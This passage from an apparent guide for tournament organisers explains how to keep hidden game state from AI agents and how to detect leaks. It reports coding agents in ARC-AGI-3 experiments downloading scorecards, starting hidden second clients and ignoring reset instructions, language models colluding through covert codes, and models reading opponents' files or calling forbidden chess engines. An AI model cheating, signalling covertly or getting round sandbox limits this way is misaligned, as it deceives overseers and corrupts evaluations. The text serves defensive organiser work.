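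The software also extracts an action from the model's reply, rejects text that does not belong in the game, and checks that the action is legal. If the reply fails these checks, the software chooses a safe legal action where it can. A model can therefore affect the game only through eight types of action, such as speaking, voting or poisoning someone.

The same restriction applies to any tool that contributes to the message. Gao and colleagues' system keeps an estimate of the other players' likely roles for each player, and in some games shows it to the model. If the tool that calculates it could read the true roles, even a vague summary would leak them. The tool therefore uses only events that the player could observe, and the software reads the true roles only after the game, to evaluate decisions.

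Serialisation leaves a language model that only receives and returns text almost no way to get hidden information except through a mistake in the message itself. But an agent that runs as a program inside the engine can still ignore the text and search the memory, as the cheating rock-paper-scissors agent did.

### Separate processes

The Simulated Car Racing Championship dealt with this problem by moving the agents out of the engine. It used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator that originally loaded its drivers into its own memory. *Simulated Car Racing Championship Competition Software Manual* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) lists three drawbacks of that design. Drivers could read the whole track and every opponent's position and speed, so two entries might use quite different information. A driver whose code ran slowly held up all the others, and competitors had to write in C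 or C++.

In the championship's version, each driver was a separate program that exchanged network messages with a server. The server sent sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of game time and waited up to 10 milliseconds for a reply. If none came, the server repeated the driver's last action. Competitors could now use any programming language, and the organisers decided exactly what a driver could sense.

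The sensors gave a driver roughly what it would notice from the car. Nineteen measured the distance to the edge of the track, up to 200 metres away, and 36 measured the distance to the nearest opponent in each direction. During the competition, the server added random errors to these readings, with a standard deviation of 10% of the range (20 metres) for the track sensors and 2% (4 metres) for the opponent sensors.

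An agent can remove much of this kind of noise by averaging. The errors were independent and the driver received 50 readings per second of game time. If the car stood still for a second, the driver could average those readings and reduce the standard error from 20 metres to 20/√50, or about 2.8 metres. A moving car could do the same if the driver allowed for its motion. Noise makes a fact slower to learn, but if the fact must stay secret for a whole match, the engine should not send it at all.

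The championship also compromised on identifiers: it could give a driver a conventional name for the track, which did not have to be its real name in TORCS. The driver could then save notes in practice and use them in the race on the same track, without learning from the name which of the simulator's tracks it was on. A rock-paper-scissors organiser could similarly give each opponent an alias, and change it whenever the agents should start afresh.

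Separate processes do not share memory by default, but two programs that run on the same computer under the same user account can usually read the same files and sometimes inspect each other's memory. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, can restrict file access by running untrusted code in a subprocess. Every attempt at input or output becomes a message to an outer program, which decides whether to allow it. Stinner recommended this kind of external barrier after giving up on his own sandbox.

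The IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions* page for 2026 lists neither the car races nor the Hearthstone contest, but the client-server design is still in use. One of the contests, Battlesnake Blackout, hides everything except the area around each snake's head. Competitors run their agents on their own computers, which exchange messages with the organisers' server. An agent therefore cannot access the engine's memory or files, but the organisers cannot control what happens on a competitor's computer. Two competitors could get around the restriction by connecting their agents and combining what their snakes see.

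### Screen images only

The Angry Birds competition, AIBIRDS, used an even stricter interface. In Angry Birds, a player fires birds from a slingshot at structures that protect pigs. In the setup described in *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018), the game ran on a server, and each agent ran on a separate computer with no internet access. An agent could read only the files in its own directory, could not communicate with other agents, and received the state of the game as screenshots of 840 by 480 pixels. According to *AIBIRDS the Angry Birds Artificial Intelligence Competition*, the server took the screenshots with a browser extension and turned the agents' decisions into simulated mouse actions.

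An agent therefore saw what a human player would see. It received no figures for an object's mass or friction and had to estimate how a structure would fall. IHSEV, the agent that came second in 2017, reconstructed each level in its own physics simulation and tried many shots there before choosing one. This was legitimate because everything in the simulation came from the pictures or general knowledge of the game.

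Screen images are attractive when the organiser cannot change the game's code, because the game's developers have already decided what a player should see. But a screen may still reveal too much if it shows debugging information or, in a card game, if the players share one view.

The AIBIRDS organisers also chose to give agents some information about their rivals through the server. Agents could ask it for the highest score anyone in their group had achieved on each level. The final had only two agents, so any highest score above an agent's own had to be its opponent's. Agents had 30 minutes to play eight levels, with unlimited attempts, and this information helped them decide which levels to spend time on.

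The main drawback of giving agents only images is that the contest also tests vision. To make entry easier, the organisers supplied software that turned a screenshot into a list of objects with approximate positions. Images also tend to limit a contest to the speed of the display. TORCS could run up to 20 times faster than normal when it showed only the results, so a minute of racing took as little as three seconds.

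The same idea works with other kinds of input. The IEEE Conference on Games also lists a 2026 contest for game sound designers in which AI agents play a fighting game using only the audio.

### Agents that can run commands

All these designs are harder to secure against an agent that can read files and write and run programs during the game, because it can search for weaknesses as it plays. A conventional entry can exploit only the weaknesses its author found beforehand.

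Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes agents that found several side channels. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it uses fewer actions. Rodionov used Codex to play the games, which had no opponent but plenty of hidden state. The agent was not supposed to try out moves where they would not count, or to know which game it was playing, because solutions to the public games might be online.

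Rodionov had taken precautions from the start. The agent ran in a Docker container, which is an isolated environment with its own files. The game's software was behind a client-server interface, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the name of the game. An audit nevertheless found these gaps:

| What early versions exposed | What Rodionov changed |
|---|---|
| The word "ARC" in code comments and environment variables (settings that programs can read) | Removed all references to ARC from the container |
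| The game's real name in the server's replies | Removed the name from the replies |
| The real name in the command that started the controller, which appeared in the list of running processes | Removed the name from the command |
| General internet access | Allowed connections only to OpenAI's services, through a separate proxy |
| Codex's web search | Switched it off |
| A second game client, which could run alongside the first | Made the software refuse it |

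The client program removed the game's name from the server's replies before passing them to the agent, but the agent could contact the server directly and receive the unfiltered replies. A client-side filter does not protect information from an agent that can bypass the client.

The agents used some of these routes. A GPT-5.5 agent in one run appears to have downloaded a scorecard or something similar for the game it was playing. A GPT-5.4 agent in an older run appears to have started a second client where it could test moves without affecting its score. Several others tried to search the web but apparently found nothing useful. The problem was most visible when Rodionov tested simpler agents with fewer constraints on their behavior. He discarded the results from the vulnerable versions.

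Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used the repaired setup in a larger study that finished in July. He describes the changes as engineering controls, not a proof of security. For example, an agent could still try to edit its own configuration to switch web search back on, although he has not seen one do so. That is reasonable evidence about the models and prompts he used, but weaker evidence about future models or about a contest in which entrants tell their agents to look for ways around the restrictions.

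Removing names also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The games were public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so both models may have been trained on information about them and could recognise them without their names. In the July study, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels in three of its four runs. Rodionov warns that this result may not carry over to unfamiliar games. An organiser who worries about recognition needs new games, such as the computer-generated ones in *GENSTRAT*.

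The experiments also show the difference between telling an agent not to do something and making it impossible. Codex was supposed to leave the RESET command to the controller, but sometimes used it anyway. In the first study, a reset before the first move of a level could restart the whole game, which would have let the agent replay levels it had finished. This happened in one reported run, and Rodionov ignored everything after the restart. In the July study, agents still sometimes disobeyed the instruction, but a reset could restart only the current level, so resetting gave them no way back to earlier ones.

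### A procedure for a new contest

The order of the work matters because even a strong container can't protect hidden information that the engine sends into it. Suppose an organiser wants to run a card game between two agents, which may be ordinary programs or language models.

1. List the hidden variables, and write down who may see each one and when. The list should include the opponent's cards, the order of the deck, the opponent's name and code, and any move that the opponent has already chosen but not yet revealed. It should also include anything from which an agent could calculate these, above all the random seed.

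2. Write the observation builder. This is the only part of the engine that should produce information for an agent, and it should start from an empty message and add the permitted items as plain text or numbers. It has to run on the engine's side. Error messages need the same care, since a message such as "card 17 is not in your opponent's hand" answers a question the agent was not entitled to ask.

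3. Run each agent in a separate process. The engine should collect both moves before it reveals either, and should have a fixed response to a late or invalid one. If the rules forbid memory between matches, it should also start a fresh process for every match. Variables like the one Danny Champion forgot to reset then disappear by themselves.

4. Remove identifiers. The opponent's name may appear in file names, comments, environment variables, process lists and server replies as well as in the observation. If agents need to refer to an opponent or a match, they can use an alias.

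5. Restrict the network and the files. Each agent should be able to read only its own directory, which the organiser should empty between matches if the rules forbid memory. A language model that runs elsewhere needs a connection to its provider, but the organiser can block all other addresses and switch off the provider's web search. Timing, storage and deliberate signals can still carry information past these barriers.

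6. Check the logs before returning them to players. The organiser needs a complete record to investigate complaints, but the players should get a version that contains only what they may know. The observation builder can produce this version too.

After that, the organiser still has to test whether the barrier works.

These steps slow a tournament less than one might expect. Lanctot and colleagues' 43 rock-paper-scissors bots form 903 pairs, so a full tournament at 1,000 rounds per match has 903,000 rounds. If passing messages between processes added a tenth of a millisecond to each round, the tournament would take about 90 seconds longer. If it added ten milliseconds, the delay would be two and a half hours, which is annoying for programs that could otherwise finish in minutes. If language models took five seconds per round, the same tournament would last 52 days when run one match at a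 time, and the delay from isolation would hardly matter.

Separate processes need not make it much harder to enter a contest either. The car racing organisers supplied clients in C++ and Java that handled the network messages, so a competitor could still begin by writing a single function. AIBIRDS provided a simple working agent. The 2026 Mahjong contest at IJCAI, an AI conference, offers a sample agent and a judge program that competitors can use to test their own agents. Most of the extra work falls on the organiser, who has to write and maintain this software.

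For a small contest among friends, direct function calls and a filtered copy may be good enough, especially if everyone publishes their code afterwards. If there is a prize, or if the results will support claims about how capable a model is, separate processes and restricted files are worth the extra work. Any agent that can run commands needs all six steps, even if nobody intends to cheat, because Rodionov's agents used forbidden routes without anyone telling them to.

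An open-code tournament, where programs may run their opponents' code, also needs a safe way for them to do so, since MeasureBot showed how dangerous it is for a program to run that code inside its own process. The engine could offer simulation as a service. A program would send a hypothetical history, and the engine would run the opponent's code in a separate process and return only the resulting move. A trap in that code could still waste time or return a misleading move, but it could not rewrite the program that requested the simulation. The organiser would have to provide the extra computing time and limit how often programs could use the service, since a simulated opponent might request simulations of its own.

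## Finding the channels the rules do not mention

Separate processes, restricted files and filtered messages block the routes an organiser has thought of. But two agents on the same computer still share its processor and disk, and agents in the same game see each other's moves. Some of these routes leak information that nobody meant to send, while others are useful mainly to partners who have agreed on a code beforehand.

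### Thinking time

An agent can often tell how long its opponent took to move. It can record the time when it returns its own move, and again when the engine sends the next observation. The gap includes the opponent's thinking time, which may depend on who the opponent is or what cards it holds.

Suppose an agent faces one of two rivals and considers them equally likely. Rival A takes 100 milliseconds per move on average and rival B takes 120, and both have normally distributed times with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The agent's best guess is A if a move takes less than 110 milliseconds and B if it takes more. A guess from one move is right 69% of the time. Averaging sixteen independent observations reduces the standard deviation to 20/√16, or 5 milliseconds. The cut-off is then two standard deviations from either rival's average, so the guess is right 98% of the time. In a match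 of 1,000 rounds, the agent would have 984 left to use whatever its author knew about that rival.

Averaging works here because the rival stays the same throughout the match. In poker, the cards change with every deal, so an agent gets only a few timings for each hand and learns much less from them. Two partners who want to communicate don't need many timings, because one of them can answer at once to send a 0 or wait half a second to send a 1.

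Random delays only increase the number of observations the agent needs. If the engine adds a delay with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, the total standard deviation rises from 20 milliseconds to √(20² + 60²), or about 63. The agent then needs 160 observations instead of 16, which a long match easily provides.

A fixed schedule is more effective. The engine collects the moves but sends the next observation only at the end of a set interval, which must be long enough for almost every move. With an interval of 150 milliseconds, rival A would be late in 0.6% of rounds and rival B in 6.7%, so an agent could tell them apart by counting late rounds. With 200 milliseconds, even B would be late only about three times in 100,000 rounds, and a match of 1,000 rounds would last 200 seconds. The method is less attractive for language models, because every turn must take as long as the slowest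 reply the organiser will accept.

An organiser can also deny programs access to a clock and limit the number of instructions they execute. Each program might get 10,000 instructions per turn and run deterministically, so that the same inputs always produce the same result. The organiser can still see how much computing a program used, but the program's opponent cannot. The tournament is also easier to repeat, because a slower computer does not change which programs finish within the limit.

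If programs may simulate each other, a program may also be able to tell from its instruction budget whether it is being simulated. The engine gives a program all 10,000 instructions, while a simulator has to run it with fewer. A program that could read its remaining budget might therefore cooperate in simulations and defect in the real match. To make this harder, the engine can hide the number and stop any program that runs out. A program can then learn whether it has at least 5,000 instructions only by using 5,000, and if it has fewer, it stops before it can act on the answer. An organiser who limits time instead can announce a range, such as 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per turn, and keep the exact limit secret, but honest programs then don't know how much analysis they have time for.

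### Names, numbers and order of play

An engine that hides the opponent's name may still reveal a number that identifies the opponent. Suppose ten entries play in the order of a public list, so that entry 1 meets entry 2, then entry 3, and so on. If entry 1 knows it is playing its fourth match, it knows its opponent is entry 5. It could learn the match number from the name of a log file, much as Rodionov's agents could find the name of their game in a list of running processes.

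The organiser can fix this by shuffling the schedule, giving every agent a new alias for each match, and using random file names, while keeping a private record of which agent was which. The engine should also decide at random which agent it calls first, because a fixed order can show an agent its place on the list.

A program that meets a copy of itself can also use the order of play to settle which copy should win. Two copies with the same inputs will make the same moves unless they randomise, so they need some difference between them before they can agree on a winner. Macrae's Core War program *Psst* used the order of play for this purpose. Macrae wrote it for a tournament round based on rock-paper-scissors, in which each program wrote its choice in one cell of the shared memory and read its opponent's choice from the cell exactly half the memory away. Those two cells were the interface,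 but both programs could also reach the rest of the memory.

Before its first move, Psst writes an unusual instruction in a cell 1,158 places from its start, then checks the cell 4,000 places further on, half the memory away. If the opponent is another copy of Psst, the same instruction will be there, and each program records that its opponent is a copy. The copy that moved first plays paper and the other plays normally. Macrae's comments describe this opening round as a fixed win. From then on, the winner of the previous round plays scissors and the loser plays paper, so the same copy wins every time.

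Macrae wanted Psst to score 1,000 wins to nil when it fought itself, and he hoped that the tournament would count the first copy's result. Core War programs keep data from one round to the next in a store called P-space. Both copies of Psst shared this store, so an instruction left there about what to play would be the same for both and could not by itself make one win and the other lose.

If the organiser gives each program private memory and has the engine pass on only the choices, programs can no longer leave marks like this. But private memory wouldn't work for ordinary Core War, where programs fight by overwriting each other. In his comments, Macrae suggested the simpler solution of leaving out matches between a program and itself.

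### Storage that outlasts a match

P-space is an official feature of Core War. In other tournaments, storage survives between matches because nobody cleared it, as may have happened with Danny Champion's variable. Such storage can undermine anonymity even if every opponent has a new alias, because an entry could save each opponent's opening moves and check for the same moves in later matches. An entry could also save this data for another entry by the same author, which could then use it against opponents it had never played.

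Starting a fresh process for each match clears the variables but not the files. Emptying the agent's directory may not be enough, because programs also write to temporary folders and caches. Even an empty file can carry a message in its name or modification time. Restoring the agent's whole environment from the same saved copy before each match, and deleting the used environment afterwards, is safer than looking for individual files.

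The engine can also restart a program on every turn and give it the full history each time. The program then keeps nothing it calculated on earlier turns, except what its moves reveal. This helps in open-code tournaments, because an opponent can simulate the program from any history without reproducing its memory. If starting a program takes 20 milliseconds, restarting both programs on every turn adds about 40 seconds to a match of 1,000 rounds.

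If an outside provider runs the language model, an organiser cannot restore the provider's computers to an earlier state. The best available precautions are to start a new conversation for each match and switch off any memory feature.

### The handshake

An organiser can close the routes above, at least in principle, without changing the game, but the moves themselves remain a channel because the opponent has to see them. Two entries can recognise each other by a handshake, which is a fixed pattern of opening moves.

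In the prisoner's dilemma, each move is to cooperate or defect, so eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns. An opponent that plays at random has a 1 in 256 chance of producing the right one. Most opponents do not play at random, so the authors have to choose the pattern carefully. Eight cooperations in a row would match every friendly program. Tit for Tat copies the pattern one move late, so any pattern with at least one defection excludes it.

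The handshake takes eight rounds, or 4% of a 200-round match. For the remaining 192 rounds, a sacrificing partner cooperates on every turn while the favored entry defects. The favored entry scores 5 points a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, for a total of 960 instead of 576. It gains 384 points this way and loses at most 24 during the handshake, compared with mutual cooperation in those eight rounds.

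The partner earns nothing in those 192 rounds, so the two programs together earn 5 points a round instead of 6. The arrangement therefore makes sense only if the authors care more about their best entry's score than about their total score.

A handshake reaches the agent through the declared observation, so it is not strictly a side channel. Both programs choose their moves from the permitted history, as the formula for a compliant agent requires. They use that history for covert signalling, which isolation can't prevent.

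### The Southampton team of 2004

The best-known handshake comes from a competition marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. *The iterated prisoners' dilemma* reports that the organisers ran competitions in July 2004 and April 2005. They let researchers submit more than one entry and added leagues with noise, in which the engine sometimes changed a player's move. On 7 October 2004, the University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with agents that could collude. The rules allowed no outside communication, so the agents recognised one another by their opening moves.

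*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes a team with one leader and many ordinary members. Each role had its own opening pattern of moves. When two members met, they cooperated for the rest of the match. When a member met the leader, the member cooperated while the leader defected. Members defected constantly against outsiders. The leader played two cooperative moves against outsiders to repair any damage from the opening, then played Tit for Tat.

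Having two patterns protected the members from impostors. Members would cooperate with a rival that copied a member's opening, but only until they noticed it defecting. To exploit them, the rival would have needed the leader's pattern, which it had little chance to learn because each pair of entries met only once.

Noise made recognition much harder. If the engine changes each move with probability γ, two teammates with a pattern of *L* moves recognise each other only if all 2*L* moves arrive unchanged, so the probability is

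*P* = (1 − γ)²ᴸ

With a tenth of the moves changed, an eight-move handshake would succeed only 19% of the time. Rogers and colleagues ran simulated tournaments and found that the best length was about seven moves without noise but only three with it. A three-move pattern is easy to match by accident, so they turned to error-correcting codes. These make a message longer so that the receiver can reconstruct it even if some parts arrive wrong. The following probabilities assume that a tenth of the moves change:

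| Opening | Moves | Outsider correctly identified | Teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pattern | 3 | 75.0% | 53.1% |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 87.5% | 72.3% |
| BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

For the 2004 competition, the team used the seven-move Hamming code and entered four groups of 28 programs, or 112 in all. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the number as 60, but the team's own paper is the better source. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, who had entered a rival team, also count 112 Southampton programs among the 223 entries. Their table for the league without noise shows how far ahead the leaders finished:

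| Place | Entry | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM, a standard program | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Slany and Kienreich) | 100,604 |

The members helped their leader by giving it points and by holding back its competitors. Not counting the handshake rounds, a leader could take 1,000 points from a member in 200 rounds, while an outsider would get about 200 if it and the member both defected. Each member could put the leader up to 800 points ahead of an outsider, so about 21 members could provide the winner's lead of 16,446 points over GRIM. Nick Jennings, who led the team, told Grossman that the team had entered far too many programs and would have won with around 20.

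The Southampton team broke no rules. Slany and Kienreich point out that the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating programs, and the organiser, Graham Kendall, told Grossman that the rules did not prohibit the team's strategy. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) quotes the complaint that the strategy "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma" because the prisoners are not supposed to communicate.

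Slany and Kienreich's team repeated its handshake during the match. Its favored program, the Godfather, opened by cooperating, and its helpers, the Hitmen, opened by defecting. The Godfather's next two moves encoded the number of rounds until the next check. For example, two defections meant 26 rounds and two cooperations meant 8. A Hitman stopped sacrificing its own score if its partner missed a check or cooperated at the wrong time, so a program that matched the opening by luck could not exploit it for long.

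### Why an organiser cannot close this route

A player who chooses between two moves can send up to one bit per round, and the organiser cannot prevent this without dictating the moves. More choices carry more information, so a poker player who can bet any whole number of chips from 1 to 100 can send up to 6.6 bits with one bet. Allowing only four bet sizes reduces this to 2 bits but also makes the game simpler.

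Noise reduces a side channel's capacity but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. If the engine changes a tenth of the moves in the prisoner's dilemma, the theoretical limit for reliable communication is about 0.53 bits per move, which is still enough for a short handshake. The capacity reaches zero only if the engine changes half of all moves, and then the players' choices no longer affect the game.

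Shorter matches are more effective. In a single simultaneous round, the players learn each other's moves too late to use them. But a single round also removes what makes the repeated game interesting, including the chance to respond to a defection.

An organiser also cannot reliably screen out teams of colluding programs by examining their code. Slany and Kienreich prove that no general procedure can decide whether two programs will collude. Under their simple definition, two programs collude if one eventually defects for a certain number of moves while the other cooperates. An author can write a program that starts to collude only after another calculation finishes. To predict whether it will collude, the organiser would have to know whether that calculation ever finishes, and Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

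The proof matters less in a real tournament, because matches have a fixed length and the organiser can run the two programs. Interpreting what they do is harder. In 2005 one league allowed only one entry per team, and Slany and Kienreich's OmegaTitForTat finished 1.2% behind a program called APavlov. Slany and Kienreich noticed that two of the weakest entries kept cooperating while APavlov defected against them, as they would have if they had been entered to help it win. But the same two programs also kept cooperating while OmegaTitForTat defected, and they had no connection to it. Both leading programs had apparently triggered this behavior by accident, with moves meant to recover from a run of defections.

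### Reducing the reward for helping

An organiser who can't stop entries from recognising each other can reduce what they gain from it. The simplest method is to limit the number of entries. Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 individually numbered clones in 2004, and the organisers admitted only one. The pair estimated that admitting all the clones would have raised their leader's score from about 96,000 points to more than 10 million.

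For the 2005 competition, the organisers limited each institution to 20 entries. Southampton still won the noisy league, now with the 15-move BCH code, but it beat the best competing player by only 5%, compared with the 13% that Rogers and colleagues give for 2004. A Godfather with 20 Hitmen won the league without noise, where members of different teams took three of the top four places. The limit reduced the largest team's advantage, but by then more researchers were entering teams.

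Eliminating low scorers between rounds should remove the helpers, since they sacrifice their own points. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes this happening in evolutionary contests, where the helpers die out quickly and the leaders lose their advantage. Rogers and colleagues found that it does not work well with noise. They tested a team of five against 18 other programs and changed a tenth of the moves:

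| Format | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|
| Ordinary round robin | 96% |
| High scorers replace low scorers | 94% |
| Lowest total score so far leaves each round | 100% |
| Lowest score in the latest round leaves | 55% |

Noise explains this difference. Ordinary programs often retaliate when noise turns a cooperation into a defection, so they earn fewer points from each other. Teammates ignore such mistakes once they recognise each other, and the helpers gain more points this way than they give to their leader. The helpers therefore finished near the top and survived. Scoring each team by its average would not have stopped them either. In the ordinary round robin, a team of just three averaged 2.31 points a round, slightly more than the best outsider.

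Organizers can also change whom the entries play. Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, proposes dividing entrants into two groups. Each entry plays only against the other group but is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from harming its opponents. The drawback is that each entry meets only about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its strength.

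Oesterheld aimed to remove spite, but a random division would not stop a team, because helpers in one group could still give points to a leader in the other and defect against the leader's rivals. The organiser can prevent this by placing all of a competitor's entries in the same group, where they never play each other or their leader's direct rivals. This works only if the organiser knows which entries belong to the same competitor.

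How an organiser rewards the winner also affects how much a team will sacrifice. To encourage collusion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) gave the tournament winner the combined payoff of all the agents. An organiser who wants to discourage collusion can pay smaller prizes to many entries, or publish the scores without declaring a single winner.

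### Agreements between authors

People can also coordinate before the tournament, where no engine can observe them. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich tested how easily they could hide a connection between entries. They submitted programs under the name Constantin Ionescu, an invented student from Timișoara, from a free Romanian e-mail account and with a few spelling mistakes in the message. These programs cooperated with Slany and Kienreich's other entries, and the organisers apparently never noticed. One of the Ionescu programs finished fifth in a league the following year.

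Checking identities would have exposed Ionescu but not a group of real people. Slany taught 750 computer science students a year and said he could in theory have persuaded all of them to enter. An organiser can require competitors to declare any agreements, but as Cosman warned about unenforceable rules, this mostly affects honest people. In the Darwin Game, lsusr avoided much of this problem by allowing such agreements.

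Organizers can also create a separate league for collusion. The Supply Chain Management League (SCML), a competition for negotiating programs, lists collusion tournaments as a separate category on its *Tournaments (all)* page. Competitors who want to study teamwork can then do so openly, without affecting the results of those who entered alone. However, competitors may still be tempted to enter a hidden team in the individual league, especially if that league carries more prestige.

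### Signals between language models

Southampton's programmers had to design a code and build it into every entry, but language models can agree on one in conversation, so their developers may not have to program it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models playing a bluffing game could accept a private channel to one other player. Those that accepted it shared private information, chose targets together and promised not to challenge each other's bluffs, although they had not been instructed to make such promises. The study measured these behaviors by searching for particular phrases, so its rates may differ from the true rates of collusion.

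That experiment supplied the channel, but in the blackjack benchmark from *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), the players hide their messages in ordinary conversation. Four language models play, and in half of the sessions two of them form a team. One keeps a running count of the cards and works it into small talk, using a code the two agreed on privately before the game. The other decodes the count and adjusts its bets. Each of the 20 team sessions uses a new code, so an organiser cannot simply ban the phrases from the last one.

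An organiser could remove the conversation or replace it with a short menu of messages, but a player's choice from the menu would still carry information. Blocking private contact before the game would make it harder for players to agree on a code, but two copies of the same model might still choose the same signal independently because of their shared training.

*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tests this possibility. A sender has to tell an isolated receiver which of two words is the target, and neither gets suggestions about how to do it. The words later swap roles, so two models that succeed only because they prefer the same word will fail when the other word is the target. Organisers testing for signalling can use the same precaution, since similar models may agree without communicating.

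Agents can signal without using language. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) examines when models playing games use numbers as an indirect code and how this affects their coordination. The organiser of a game with bids, bets or prices cannot ban numbers, because players need them to make their moves.

### Why the list is never complete

A resource can carry information if one agent can change it and another can notice the change. An organiser who checks the computer's resources against this test will usually find some that no rule mentions.

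Two agents with private directories on the same disk can, for example, communicate through the amount of free space, even if file permissions correctly stop them from opening each other's files. One agent writes a large file to send a 1 and deletes it to send a 0, and the other checks how much space is left. Separate storage quotas solve the problem, provided that each agent can see only its own.

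Process numbers can also reveal an opponent's activity. Many operating systems number new processes roughly in order, so an agent that starts two processes can estimate how many other processes started between them. Giving each agent a separate set of process numbers removes this signal. Two language models that use the same account may also share a limit on requests to the provider. If one reaches the limit, the other finds out when the provider refuses its next request.

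The organiser can remedy each of these channels, but only after learning that the resource behind it exists. Many of these resources belong to the operating system, the hardware or an outside service, and an update can add new ones without any change to the game. Giving each agent its own computer would remove most of them. The agents would still share the engine and the record of moves, which both have to read and change to play.

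## Testing for a leak and judging a suspected breach

An agent may have breached an information restriction even if every known channel was closed. To check, an organiser can replay a match with the same observations but a different hidden state. The change should not affect how a compliant agent plays.

### The substitution test

Suppose a poker agent folded to a large bet when its opponent held an ace. To find out whether the agent somehow saw the ace, the organiser replays the match with a seven in its place:

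1. Record everything the agent received during the match, its random seed, and a copy of its environment from before the first move.
2. Replay the match unchanged several times. If the agent's moves vary, they depend on something that the organiser has not fixed, such as the clock. The organiser then has to compare frequencies instead of single moves.
3. Choose another hidden state that fits the same observations. Giving the opponent a seven also means taking that seven out of the deck and putting the ace there.
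4. Restore the agent's environment and replay the match with the new hidden state, sending the agent the recorded observations.
5. Look for the first move that differs, then repeat with other hidden states and other matches.

If the unchanged replays all agreed, a single different move is strong evidence of a leak, because the organiser changed only the hidden state.

The replay has to start at the beginning of the match. If an agent learned its opponent's name in round 1 and saved it, a copy of its memory from round 500 would already contain the name. The agent would then make the same moves whatever the organiser changed.

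To test for a leak in rock-paper-scissors, the organiser can try all three of the opponent's possible moves. The agent that read the engine's variable "move_b" would answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. An agent that uses a leak in only 1% of positions is harder to catch, because the organiser would have to test about 300 positions for a 95% chance of including one where the agent uses it.

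Organisers usually cannot fix the randomness of a language model that an outside provider runs, so they have to replay the same position many times with each hidden state. Suppose the agent calls the bet with probability *p* when the opponent holds a seven and *q* when it holds an ace. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of replays for each hidden state is about

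*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

If the agent calls half the time against the seven, this gives:

| Calls against the ace | Replays needed for each card |
|---|---|
| 30% | 91 |
| 40% | 385 |
| 45% | 1,562 |
| 49% | about 39,000 |

At five seconds a move, detecting a drop to 40% takes about an hour, and detecting a drop to 49% takes four and a half days. An organiser who tests 100 positions this way should expect about five false alarms and retest suspicious positions with new replays before accusing anyone.

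The test finds only leaks that the replay reproduces. If the organiser sends the recorded moves without delay, an agent that had recognised its opponent by the opponent's thinking time can no longer do so. An agent that looks for the name "move_b" will find nothing if the test program uses another name. The organiser should therefore replay matches on the same machine, with the same engine and a running opponent.

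An agent can also pass a substitution test because it ignores most of what it receives, whether permitted or not. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model's action changes when the game state does. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, a Mistral model ignored the state at 60% to 64% of decision points, and a Qwen model at 24% to 28%. A substitution test is most informative in positions where the agent reacts to information it is allowed to have.

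### Planting values for a cheating agent to find

An organiser can also store a false value where only a cheating agent would look. A rock-paper-scissors engine could keep the opponent's real move in another process and put a random one in "move_b". A cheating agent would then play the move that beats the false one. An honest agent does this by chance in a third of rounds, so its chance of doing it 20 times in a row is about 1 in 3.5 billion. The false value also protects the match, because the cheating agent gains nothing by using it.

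In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted real information and recorded which agents opened it. Twelve language models played text games with access to a simulated file system. In eight two-player games, one file contained both players' instructions, and anything a model wrote in a second file appeared in its opponent's observations. The software automatically flagged every use of these files, so the researchers didn't have to infer cheating from a model's play.

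Models played three games in a row and kept their memory from one game to the next. Five models never read their opponent's instructions, while GLM-5.1 did so in 60% of these sequences. Writing to the opponent was rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did it in 31% of sequences, and no other model did it in more than 6%.

Opening a file does not prove that a model intended to cheat. Roth and colleagues told the models to follow the rules of the game, but did not tell them which files were off limits. They also mentioned that the file system contained summaries of past matches, so a model might have opened the wrong file while looking for those. Roth and colleagues accept that some models may have acted out of curiosity.

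A model's next action is better evidence. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro read that its opponent really needed only 50 cents, and decided to ask for $1.50. Repeated breaches are also less likely to be accidental. In a separate experiment with ten word puzzles in a row, models that had cheated once nearly always did so again. But in some games the models apparently could not use what they had found to gain an advantage, so an organiser who looked only at the results would have missed the breach.

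*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding an opportunity to cheat and using it. In its chess and Go games, a model could find the address of a game engine in its opponent's configuration file, but only calling the engine counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine, GPT-6 Astra called it in 25% of games, and Grok 4.7 called it in all of them.

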